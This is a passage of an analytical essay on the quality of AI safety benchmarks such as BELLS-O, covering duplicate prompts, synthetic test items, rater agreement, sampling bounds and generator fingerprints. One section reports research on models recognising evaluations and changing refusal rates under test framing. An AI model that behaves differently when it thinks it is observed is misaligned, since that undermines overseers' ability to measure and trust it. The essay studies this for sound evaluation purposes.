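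Both datasets also contain near-duplicate prompts. In AdvBench, more than 45% of the 520 prompts are near-identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. In HarmBench, 16% are duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its maths comparison sample. Part of the difference is harmless, because prompts about a few kinds of crime will naturally share more vocabulary than maths problems do.

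Golchin and Wetter consider a prompt realistic if it reads like one from a skilled attacker who hides the purpose of the request. That standard suits fraud or cyberattacks, but a person in a crisis may ask about self-harm directly, so blunt wording is realistic there. The standard should therefore depend on who is likely to send the prompt. BELLS-O draws some of its existing prompts from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which fits the finding that all 24 supervisors did better on existing prompts than on hand-written ones.

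### Model-written and human-written test items

The most careful comparison of generated and human-written items comes from reading comprehension. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two human-written benchmarks. CondaQA tests understanding of negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They refined their instructions over several rounds, until 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines.

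Sixteen language researchers then saw generated and human-written items side by side, in random order. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid and 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The generated questions didn't look worse, but with only about 30 questions of each kind, these differences are too small to show that the generated ones were better.

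The generated items were easier, though. For the next test, the researchers kept only those that they had judged valid and whose answers people agreed on, and ran five models on both versions. The table gives accuracy for CondaQA and a partial-credit score for DROP, both in percent.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
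| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. The models kept the same order on DROP, where the gains were large but fairly even, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first. A ranking can stay the same despite a large drop in difficulty if the drop is similar for all systems, but nobody can know in advance whether it will be.

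A stricter measure on CondaQA gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all its edited versions. By that measure, the three OpenAI models did better on the generated benchmark and the other two did worse, with Llama falling from first place to last. An OpenAI model wrote the generated items, so self-bias is one possible explanation. But the percentages correspond to fewer than 50 such sets of questions in each benchmark, and changing a few answers would change the ranking.

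Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items may be easier because they contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human-written ones. As partial evidence, they note that the human-written CondaQA questions tend to be much longer. They also suggest that their own step-by-step instructions and filters may have made the items more valid but less difficult. The same could happen in a safety benchmark that filters prompts for clarity. Generation doesn't always make a test easier, however. In BELLS-O, the synthetic prompts are slightly easier than the others for most supervisors, but the NodeSyn queries on self-harm drew more flags than human-written ones. Gill and colleagues studied one generator and didn't compare the diversity of the items, so it remains unclear whether generated sets are also less diverse.

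Asking a generator for harder prompts may not help much, because models estimate difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' estimates with the measured difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. The language models did worse than ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, and all of them had trouble identifying the hard questions. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Difficulty for students isn't the same as difficulty for a supervisor, but the result is a good reason to doubt difficulty levels set only by the generator's instructions, such as the three levels in DiagBase. Benchmark makers can measure difficulty by running several systems on the prompts, but discarding the easy ones would bring back the selection problem seen in OR-Bench.

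### Prompts that look like tests

Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. It measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

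However, the test transcripts contained many short questions and the real ones many coding sessions, so the models may partly have recognised the format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 37 smaller open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts in which a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had seemed good at recognising tests dropped to chance, because they had mostly been recognising benchmark formatting.

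The model that wrote a text also affects how much the text resembles a test. In a separate experiment, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge transcripts of real use that the same six models had produced. Differences between the producing models accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Judges rated transcripts from their own model family about the same as others, so the differences came mainly from the writer's style. The choice of generator may therefore affect how artificial a synthetic prompt looks. The effect is probably weaker in BELLS-O's prompts of 5 to 25 words than in long transcripts, which contain many more clues.

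It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 HarmBench prompts and varied the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain prompts, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. These results show that framing changes refusal rates, but not that models behave better because they are observed, or that they spot tests on their own. Even so, a refusal rate measured on prompts with an obvious test format may not hold for the same requests in ordinary conversation.

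Supervisors are less likely to behave differently in a test, since they classify text both there and in use, but they can still respond to an artificial style. The BELLS-O generator wrote about a third of the harmful prompts in the input set but none of the benign ones. If a supervisor associates the generator's style with harmful requests, it will detect more of these prompts without raising more false alarms, and its score will overstate its performance with real users. Adding harmless prompts from the same generator, reworded in the same way, would reveal the problem, because such a supervisor would flag them too.

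## Checking a sub-sample, or having several people rate every item

Anyone checking a synthetic dataset has to decide how many samples people will read (coverage) and how many people will judge each one (replication). These decisions are separate, since one person can read every sample or five people can all read the same fifty. Discussions often merge them because "sub-sample review" suggests one person reading part of a dataset, while "multi-rater annotation" suggests several people reading all of it.

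Checking more items and having more people rate each item catch different errors. Checking only a sub-sample leaves any errors in the unread items. When only one person rates each item, errors can remain because that person missed them or because the label reflects only their idea of harm.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated samples are faulty and a reader notices four faults out of five. One person who reads all 1,000 removes 40 faults and leaves 10. Someone who reads a random 200, and removes only the faults found there, takes out about 8 and leaves 42. A second full reading would leave about 2 faults if the two readers' mistakes were independent, but in practice it helps less, because the faults that one person misses tend to be subtle. To clean up a dataset, it therefore makes sense to have every sample read once before any is read a second time.

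### What the BELLS-O authors checked

In the June version of their paper, Waibl and colleagues mentioned only sub-sample checks among the limitations, but elsewhere they said they had confirmed the synthetic input prompts by hand. This made it hard to tell how many of the prompts anyone had read, though the November version is clearer.

| Part of BELLS-O | Samples | Read by people | Readers per sample |
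|---|---|---|---|
| Input prompts | 1,400 | All | 2 |
| Harmful output pairs | 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| Benign output pairs | 300 | All | Not stated |
| Jailbreak samples | 6,406 | Sub-samples of unstated size | Not stated |

The two authors who approved the input prompts discussed their disagreements. For the harmful outputs, one author read 20 pairs in each of the ten categories to check that each pair was coherent and fitted its category, and that the response gave explicit, instructive harmful information. The benign responses came from the same generator, with its standard system prompt instead of the harmful one, and the authors confirmed all of them by hand. For the jailbreak set, the authors tested their automatic filters on sub-samples and adjusted them until the filters were strict.

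The input set was therefore checked much better than the June version suggested. The harmful outputs were checked less well, since people read only a fifth of them. Reviewers also approve only the wording they see, so a sample needs to be checked again if a model later rewords it.

The authors report no agreement statistic and, apart from the 74 failed translations, no rejection counts.

### What a clean sub-sample rules out

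Suppose a category contains *N* pairs, *f* of them faulty, and someone reads *n* pairs drawn at random. The probability that the reader finds no fault is

C(*N* − *f*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a BELLS-O output category, *N* is 100 and *n* is 20. If 10 of the 100 pairs are faulty, the reader sees none of them about 9.5% of the time. If all ten categories were this bad, the chance that at least one would look flawless is 63%.

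The same formula gives an upper bound on how many faulty pairs could remain when a check finds none. A sample of 20 would miss every faulty pair 5.7% of the time if the category had 12, and 4.4% of the time if it had 13. So at 95% confidence, a sample of 20 with no faults rules out 13 or more faulty pairs, but not 12. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes.

| Pairs read, none faulty | Most faulty pairs still compatible | Share of the set |
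|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 50 of 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 78 of 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

A reader can learn much more about the whole output set from a sample of 200 than about one category from a sample of 20. Both samples cover a fifth of the pairs, but the number of pairs read matters more than the fraction. With a bound of 13 faults for the whole set, up to 12 could be in the same category, so the bound doesn't mean there are only one or two per category. A reader who wants to know which supervisor is best at recognising responses about self-harm, for example, has to use the weaker bound for that category.

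Even 13 faulty pairs are a lot compared with the gaps between the best supervisors. On the output set, ministral-3b-2512 detects 96.1% of the harmful pairs, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B 95.8%, GPT-5.2 95.4%, gpt-oss-120b 94.6% and PolyGuard-Qwen 94.3%. The gap between first and fifth place is 1.8 points, and the gap between first and second is 0.3 points, or three pairs. If 13 pairs labelled "harmful" were harmless, a supervisor that flagged them all would gain 1.3 points over one that correctly let them through.

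Mislabelled pairs of this kind could well help the current leader, ministral-3b-2512. It flags 6.9% of the benign output pairs, whereas Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flags none, so the Mistral model is more likely to flag a harmless response that someone has labelled "harmful".

Waibl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of these five supervisors, so they don't claim that the order is real. But their tests and margins of error account only for the limited number of samples, so any labelling errors add further uncertainty.

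### Why the rejection counts matter

All these bounds assume that the author who read the output pairs found nothing wrong. One faulty pair among the 20 in a category would raise the bound from 12 to 19, and two would raise it to 26. The paper doesn't report how many faulty pairs were found in any category, so readers can't tell which bound applies.

Replacing the faulty pairs found in a sub-sample leaves any faults in the unread pairs. If a reader checks 20 of a category's 100 pairs and replaces the one faulty pair, the best guess is that four of the other 80 are faulty too. The sensible response would be to read more of that category. A published count of faults would let others see whether this had been necessary.

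Tencent's DiagBase paper reports a count that works out to 12 unsuitable prompts among the 336 reviewed, or 3.6%. If the 336 were a random sample, the true share is probably between 2% and 6%, or roughly 50 to 150 prompts in the whole set. A user can use this estimate to judge whether a two-point difference in DiagBase scores is meaningful.

Two people read every BELLS-O input prompt, so there is no sampling bound to compute. Rejection counts would still show how many of the generator's prompts were unusable. If BELLS-O had also reported how often the two reviewers disagreed before discussing the prompts, readers could judge how clear the criteria were.

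### Faults that the jailbreak set copies

Jailbreak samples inherit the label of their base prompt, so a supervisor that correctly classifies a mislabelled request as harmless may be marked wrong up to nine times instead of once. Six mislabelled prompts among the 620 labelled harmful could produce 54 mislabelled samples among the 5,507 labelled harmful.

The share of faulty samples stays at about 1%, but the faults are no longer independent. Someone who checks 200 random jailbreak samples will often see the same base prompt twice, so they learn less about the base prompts than they would from checking 200 different ones. It is more efficient to check the base prompts first and then check only whether each transformation preserved the request.

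BELLS-O's base prompts are well checked, since two authors had already approved all of them as part of the input set. It is still unclear whether the language models that wrote some of the jailbreak samples kept the harmful request. The authors tested the filters that check for this on sub-samples but didn't publish the results.

A bad base prompt has a larger effect among the benign samples. The jailbreak set has 100 benign base prompts and 899 samples built on them, so one bad base prompt can change the false-positive rate by about one percentage point. BET has only ten harmful requests, so one mislabelled request would spoil about a tenth of the attacks, but several people could easily check all ten.

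### Inter-rater agreement

When two people judge the same samples independently, the simplest measure of their agreement is the share of samples on which they give the same verdict. This share can be high by chance alone when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two people who each accept a random 95% of the samples without reading them will agree on about 90% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

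kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Related measures, such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, handle more than two raters.

Suppose two raters each accept 95% of 1,000 samples and agree on 92%. By chance, they would both accept a sample with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both reject it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.16.

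The number of samples in each cell makes it clear why kappa is so low:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 910 | 40 |
| First rater rejects | 40 | 10 |

The raters each rejected 50 samples but had only 10 rejections in common. They agree that most of the set is fine but hardly agree on which samples are bad. Since the purpose of the review is to find the bad samples, the 92% agreement is misleading. For a kappa of 0.8, they would need to agree on about 98% of the samples and have about 40 of their 50 rejections in common.

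When rejections are rare, a few changed verdicts can move kappa a lot, so a low value may come from a handful of samples. A benchmark maker should therefore publish the whole table of verdicts along with kappa. It also helps to give raters a more even mix, for instance by adding benign samples and candidates that an earlier reader rejected, so that they don't learn that "accept" is nearly always the right answer.

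High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because raters can share a mistake. The two BELLS-O raters had both worked on the benchmark and knew each prompt's intended label. A better test would be to have outsiders rate the prompts using only the category descriptions.

### How much people disagree about safety

Few safety datasets have enough ratings per item to measure disagreement well. The best suited is DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 123 of its raters judged every conversation, which is rare. Two larger datasets divide the work among thousands of people: a Stanford collection of social media comments rated for toxicity, and D3code, whose raters from 21 countries judge whether texts are offensive.

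In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to each of the three. In this model, each item has its own answer probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. If *A* is the sum of that distribution's parameters, the chance-corrected agreement between two random raters is 1 / (1 + *A*). The published parameters imply the following levels of agreement.

| Dataset | Items | Raters in total | Implied agreement | Expected by chance | Implied kappa |
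|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 107,620 | 17,280 | 64% | 50% | 0.27 |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 51% | 46% | 0.10 |
| D3code | 4,554 | 4,309 | 61% | 56% | 0.10 |

These values are rough because the fit was checked only against how common each answer is overall, not against how much raters differ on single items. But they are so low that, even with a moderate error, one person's verdict on this kind of material would be a poor predictor of another's.

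Agreement can be low even when raters are careful. DICES and D3code recruited a wide range of people specifically to study disagreement. Raters should agree much more on the clearly harmful requests in BELLS-O, though nobody has measured this.

How many raters an item needs depends on this agreement. *PainterBench*, a benchmark of drawings by AI models, has a simple way to work it out. If *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

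*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. *PainterBench* (2026) sets a target of 0.75, which requires at least 3 × (1 − *r*) / *r* raters. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, the correlation for creativity was 0.39, so five raters would be enough.

Kappa can be used in place of the correlation when the question has two possible answers. At D3code's implied kappa of 0.10, reaching the target would take the average of 27 raters. At the toxicity dataset's 0.27 it would take nine, and at 0.8 one rater would be enough. So the usual three or five raters per item are more than necessary when the material is clear, but not enough when it is contested.

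### More items or more raters

A benchmark maker with a budget of 2,500 ratings has to choose between, for example, rating 2,500 items once each and rating 250 items ten times each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this to reviewing a restaurant by asking either 1,000 people to try one meal each or 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues studied this choice by simulation. They generated human ratings from models fitted to real datasets, then simulated two AI models, one that answers as the human raters do and one with some noise added. They tested how reliably different combinations of items and raters identified the better AI model.

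Whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item depends on how one scores the models. If the score is accuracy against the majority verdict, more items usually help more. With 2,500 ratings based on the toxicity data, the better model came out ahead in 86% of the trials when each item had one rating. This fell to 65% with ten ratings for each of 250 items, and to 23% with 250 ratings for each of ten items. With only ten items, many trials probably ended in a tie.

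If the score instead compares the spread of human answers with the spread of the model's answers, more raters per item help. For the three safety datasets, the smallest budgets that gave a significant result with this score were 500 to 1,000 ratings, with 80 to 140 raters per item. For accuracy, they were 1,000 to 2,500 ratings, with one or two raters per item.

Korn and Welty, who co-wrote the paper, say that the usual one to five raters are often not enough, and that reliable results often take more than ten. That advice fits benchmarks that try to capture a range of opinion. BELLS-O instead compares each supervisor's verdict with a single label, much like the accuracy case, where the simulations favour more items.

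Other research is divided on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a machine translation study, found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice, but it had only three ratings per item to draw on. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible.

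The 2025 simulations also treat every rating as independent. In reality, a rater's bias, such as strictness, affects every item that person judges. The 2026 study accounts for this by resampling real raters along with their verdicts. In the toxicity data, the same people rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment was still best, but more comments had to be rated.

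On DICES, the 2026 study needed 5,000 ratings for accuracy and did best with 40 raters per conversation, whereas the 2025 simulation needed 1,000 ratings and one rater per conversation. The two studies simulate the data differently, so the cause of the change isn't clear. Still, the change is a good reason not to assume that one rater per conversation is generally enough for accuracy.

These simulations also differ from a check of synthetic prompts because they test whether a set of ratings can distinguish two models. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many items, but errors in a synthetic benchmark may not be random. If a generator regularly writes harmless requests that sound sinister, and a lone reviewer regularly accepts them, adding items only repeats the error. A second reviewer with different habits could reveal it on quite a small sample.

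### Do clear-cut samples need several raters?

BELLS-O leaves out borderline samples on purpose, which is the best argument for light review. People may disagree about whether a rude joke is harmful, but few would disagree about a request for help with poisoning someone. If the samples are as clear as intended, a second opinion adds little, and reviewers' time is better spent writing more prompts or covering more kinds of harm. Each extra reviewer also exposes another person to unpleasant material.

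This argument is convincing about the number of raters, but it assumes the samples are clear, which is what the check is meant to establish. The authors intended them to be clear, yet the debatable prompt about a group sex event passed their review. Agreement between independent raters is the most direct evidence of whether they succeeded. Clarity is also only a reason to have fewer people read each pair. It doesn't justify leaving pairs unread, and there are 800 harmful output pairs that nobody is reported to have read.

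The supervisors' results can help choose which items to check by hand. On the input set, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 of those, so the top two systems both judged the other 33 harmless. On the output set, the top two systems had 13 missed pairs in common. These 46 items may be subtle cases that the benchmark rightly includes, or they may be mislabeled. Somebody could read them all in an afternoon.

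Reviewers should see the samples that the supervisors missed mixed with others, without knowing which are which, and apply the same standard to all of them. Otherwise the review could end up deleting whatever the leading systems get wrong, which would raise their scores, just as selection by model behaviour distorted OR-Bench.

### Correcting a model judge with a human sample

A language model can check thousands of samples in a few hours, but it makes mistakes, and some of them are systematic. A method called prediction-powered inference combines its verdicts with a small number of human ones. The model judges every sample, people judge a random part, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the model's result for the whole set:

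estimated fault rate = model's rate on all samples + (human rate − model's rate) on the shared samples.

Suppose a model judge marks 50 of 1,000 output pairs as faulty, or 5%. People then check 200 of the pairs, chosen at random. The model had marked 12 of these as faulty. The people clear four of the 12 and find one faulty pair that the model missed, so they count nine. On these 200 pairs, the model's rate is 6% and the human rate is 4.5%. Subtracting the 1.5-point difference from the model's overall rate of 5% gives an estimate of 3.5% for the whole set.

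The human sample alone would give an estimate of 4.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The combined estimate has a smaller margin, about 2.0 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from pairs on which the model and the people disagreed, and there were only five. People working without the model would have to read about 300 pairs to match that precision. The margins are approximate because there were so few disagreements.

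The method works even if the model judge is biased, as long as the human sample is random and nobody has used that sample to tune the judge. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, and in the simple version described here, a very poor one can make it less precise than an estimate from the human sample alone. Some versions therefore give the judge less weight when its ratings often differ from people's.

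The correction estimates how many samples are faulty but doesn't identify them, apart from those that people read. It also treats the human verdicts as the truth, so if one person provides them all, that person's mistakes go straight into the estimate. Several raters are worthwhile here, because having three people judge the same 200 pairs would improve the standard by which the whole set is measured.

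The jailbreak filters in BELLS-O are model judges of this kind. The authors compared the filters' verdicts with their own on sub-samples, but used the results to adjust the filters. To estimate how many bad samples remain, they would need a random sample that they had not used for the adjustment.

### An affordable mixed design

For a set like the BELLS-O outputs, having one person read every item and three people read some of them seems a sensible compromise. The table shows the work this would take for 1,000 harmful pairs if about 100 were disputed.

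| Step | Pairs | Readings per pair | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads every pair and records a verdict | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Two outsiders judge a mixed batch without seeing the labels | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Two more people judge the disputed pairs | 100 | 2 | 200 |

The mixed batch would contain 150 random pairs that the first reader accepted and 50 that are benign or that the reader rejected, so that the agreement statistic is meaningful. The disputed pairs would include those on which the readers disagreed and those that several leading supervisors missed. The total is 1,600 readings, compared with 3,000 if three people read everything. At two minutes per reading, that is about 53 hours instead of 100.

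A small pilot can show whether two outsiders are enough. *PainterBench* first runs its full rating procedure on 30 drawings, then calculates the number of raters from the lower end of the estimated agreement, up to a maximum of 25. This cautious method gives 12 raters for creativity. A safety benchmark with clear samples should need far fewer. If the pilot shows that it needs about as many, the samples are less clear than their makers thought.

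If nobody has time to read all 1,000 pairs, a model judge could rate them all, and people could read a random 200 or 300 to correct its estimate. That would be enough to describe the whole set. To describe each category, the benchmark's makers would have to read most of the pairs or publish category scores with a wider margin of error.

The jailbreak set needs a different approach because two people have already approved its base prompts. A program can decode the Base64 and ROT13 samples and compare them with the originals, so people can concentrate on the samples that a language model wrote. If someone reads 60 of the 620 harmful samples in one slot and finds no fault, up to 28 of the 620 (4.5%) could still be faulty. Translations into rare languages also need a reader who knows the language, which may be the most expensive part of the check.

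## What a generator fingerprint is, and how it can raise scores

Two people read every input prompt in BELLS-O, so they could judge whether each one was harmful, but they could hardly have noticed if the generator used a common word slightly more often than other models do. A generator fingerprint usually consists of many small regularities like this, so it is more visible across a body of text than in any one sentence.

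Generator fingerprints are unintentional. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, call these patterns "natural fingerprints" to distinguish them from marks that developers build in deliberately. Several other things can also tie a benchmark to a particular model and are easy to confuse with a fingerprint.

| Phenomenon | Where it comes from | Whom it may favour |
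|---|---|---|
| Generator fingerprint | The generator's own habits of writing | The generator and its relatives |
| Watermark | A provider alters the text during generation so that a detector can recognise it later | Normally nobody |
| Generic machine style | Habits that many models share | Any system that associates this style with harm |
| Leaked test data | A system's training data contained the test prompts | The systems trained on them |
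| A judge's self-preference | A model grades answers and rates its own too highly | The judge |
| Selector influence | A model chose which prompts to keep | The selector and its relatives |

Each of these needs a different remedy. Writing new prompts fixes a leak, but the new prompts may have the same fingerprint as the old ones. Scoring verdicts against fixed labels, as BELLS-O does, avoids a judge's self-preference but doesn't change the prompts. Rewording a prompt doesn't undo a selector's decision to include it.

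Generic machine style is the hardest to separate from a fingerprint, since both consist of habits of phrasing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models could recognise each from a single text, with no special training and no list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated documents as machine-written. When asked which lab's model had written a story, news article or op-ed, Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but neither it nor Gemini 4 Argon got more than 35% right for the other eight labs. A reader can therefore recognise a text as machine-written without being able to reliably tell which model wrote it.

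### Words, sentences and scenarios

A fingerprint can lie in the wording, the sentence structure, or the choice of topic or scenario. Suppose two generators each write a hundred requests about fraud. One might start many more of its requests with "What's the best way to" than the other does, or regularly add a clause that explains why the user is asking. One might also write often about fake charities, while the other writes more about fake landlords.

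Most of the evidence concerns words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek V3. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers then removed different kinds of information from the answers and retrained the classifier.

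| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the sentences but lowers accuracy by only about six points, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify which model wrote most of the answers. The distinguishing words are often ordinary. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on", and used "the" and "and" less than the other models.

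Sentence form also helps identify which model wrote a text, though apparently less than wording does. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that models differ in how often they use each part of speech. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well different features identify which of eight models wrote an answer, a task where random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. Patterns of words and characters were right 80.1% of the time. Grammar and general vocabulary statistics, such as how varied the words are, reached 60.7%, and length, layout and punctuation reached 52.4%. Combining all of these with a numerical representation of meaning gave 81.4%, barely more than word and character patterns alone.

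Studies like these reveal little about the choice of scenario, because they give every model the same prompts. A benchmark's generator has more freedom. In BELLS-O, it sorted the seeds into subtypes and invented new requests for each, so its preferences can also affect what the requests are about. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study of machine translation, provides some evidence of such preferences. Three models wrote source texts on many topics in Bemba, an African language, and Aymara, a South American one. Each model's texts resembled its own texts on other topics more than they resembled another model's. The similarity measure compares strings of characters, so it picks up repeated wording as well as repeated ideas.

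### How reliably classifiers identify a model

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model family a text came from, even when the subject or the model version was new to the classifier. The table shows their results alongside those of the other studies that trained a classifier and reported its accuracy.

| Study | Candidates | Text | Accuracy | Guessing |
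|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5 chat models | Answers to general prompts | 97.1% | 20% |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 6 pretrained models | Continuations of web pages | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Modarres and colleagues | 8 models from different families | Answers, mostly over 50 words | 81.4% | 12.5% |
| Ko and colleagues, familiar conditions | 5 families | 90 to 220 words | 99.7% | 20% |
| Ko and colleagues, new subjects and versions | The same 5 families | 90 to 220 words | 74.3% | 20% |

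McGovern and colleagues instead reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. A perfect score is 1. On a dataset of human, ChatGPT and Claude texts, a simple classifier scored 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because the candidates, texts and classifiers differ, but all of them are far above guessing. It would be surprising if a benchmark generator had no fingerprint. Suzuki and colleagues found that even tiny differences in training produce one. They trained three models of the same size on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified the right model 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

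The case for self-bias in BELLS-O also depends on related models sharing a style, since the generator and the Mistral supervisor under suspicion are different models. The evidence for such a resemblance is mixed. McGovern and colleagues found that LLaMA models of different sizes used parts of speech in very similar proportions, but models from the BigScience project did not. Modarres and colleagues could tell the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 apart only 61.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they could tell two 24B versions of Mistral Small apart 94.4% of the time. The two Mistral models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a Llama model, but models with the same brand name can clearly differ in style.

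Ko and colleagues tested more directly for a style shared by a whole model family. They trained a classifier on the oldest of four versions from each family, Mistral included, and tested it on the other three. Accuracy on familiar subjects fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, so some of the fingerprint carries over between versions, though some is specific to the individual model.

Models can also become similar through their training data. When Sun and colleagues trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could then tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A guardrail trained on synthetic examples may therefore resemble the model that generated them, even if it is built on another company's model. Desai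 and colleagues suspect that training on other models' outputs explains some of their results, such as current models usually attributing texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Grouping supervisors by developer to look for self-bias can miss these similarities.

### Are short prompts enough?

The synthetic input prompts in BELLS-O began as requests of 5 to 25 words, and none of these studies tests complete texts that short. McGovern and colleagues used texts of 300 to 500 words and warn that shorter ones may not give enough signal. But when Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

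They even reached about 50% with only the first token of an answer, which is a word or part of one. But an answer's first word is unusually revealing, because chat models have stock openings such as "Certainly". Those openings wouldn't appear in a request for help with a crime, so this result doesn't show that a five-word prompt would be enough.

Modarres and colleagues tested 50-word excerpts from answers that another model had reworded and a script had stripped of all punctuation and formatting. Accuracy was about 22% for excerpts from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% for those from the end, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy also depended on the task. On unaltered answers to an unfamiliar set of prompts, a classifier identified the source of 95.3% of arguments and advice but only 35.9% of rewritten passages, where the model had little freedom. A generator that writes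 a short request for a fixed category has little room for style, though it still has some choice of scenario.

So one BELLS-O prompt probably reveals its generator only weakly, though all 380 together could still reveal it clearly. Suppose a classifier choosing between two possible generators is right 55% of the time on a single prompt. If its errors are independent, its majority verdict across all 380 will be right about 97% of the time. But a supervisor judges one prompt at a time, so a fingerprint that a researcher can easily demonstrate on the whole benchmark may be nearly useless to the supervisor.

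A fingerprint has more opportunity to appear in the output set because the responses are longer and the same generator wrote all of them. If self-bias affects BELLS-O, it should be easier to find there.

### From a recognisable text to a higher score

For a fingerprint to give a related supervisor an unfair advantage, five things must be true:

1. The generator's prompts have a fingerprint.
2. The fingerprint is still there after selection and rewording.
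3. A supervisor responds to it when judging a single prompt.
4. This response makes a "harmful" verdict more likely.
5. The effect is stronger for the generator's relatives than for other supervisors.

The attribution studies support the first premise, though they used longer and mostly harmless texts. The second premise depends on how well rewording works. The remaining three are about the supervisor, and a classifier's success is weak evidence for them. The classifiers in these studies were trained on thousands of labelled examples to identify authorship, whereas a supervisor's task is to detect harm, and it may not use the features that reveal authorship.

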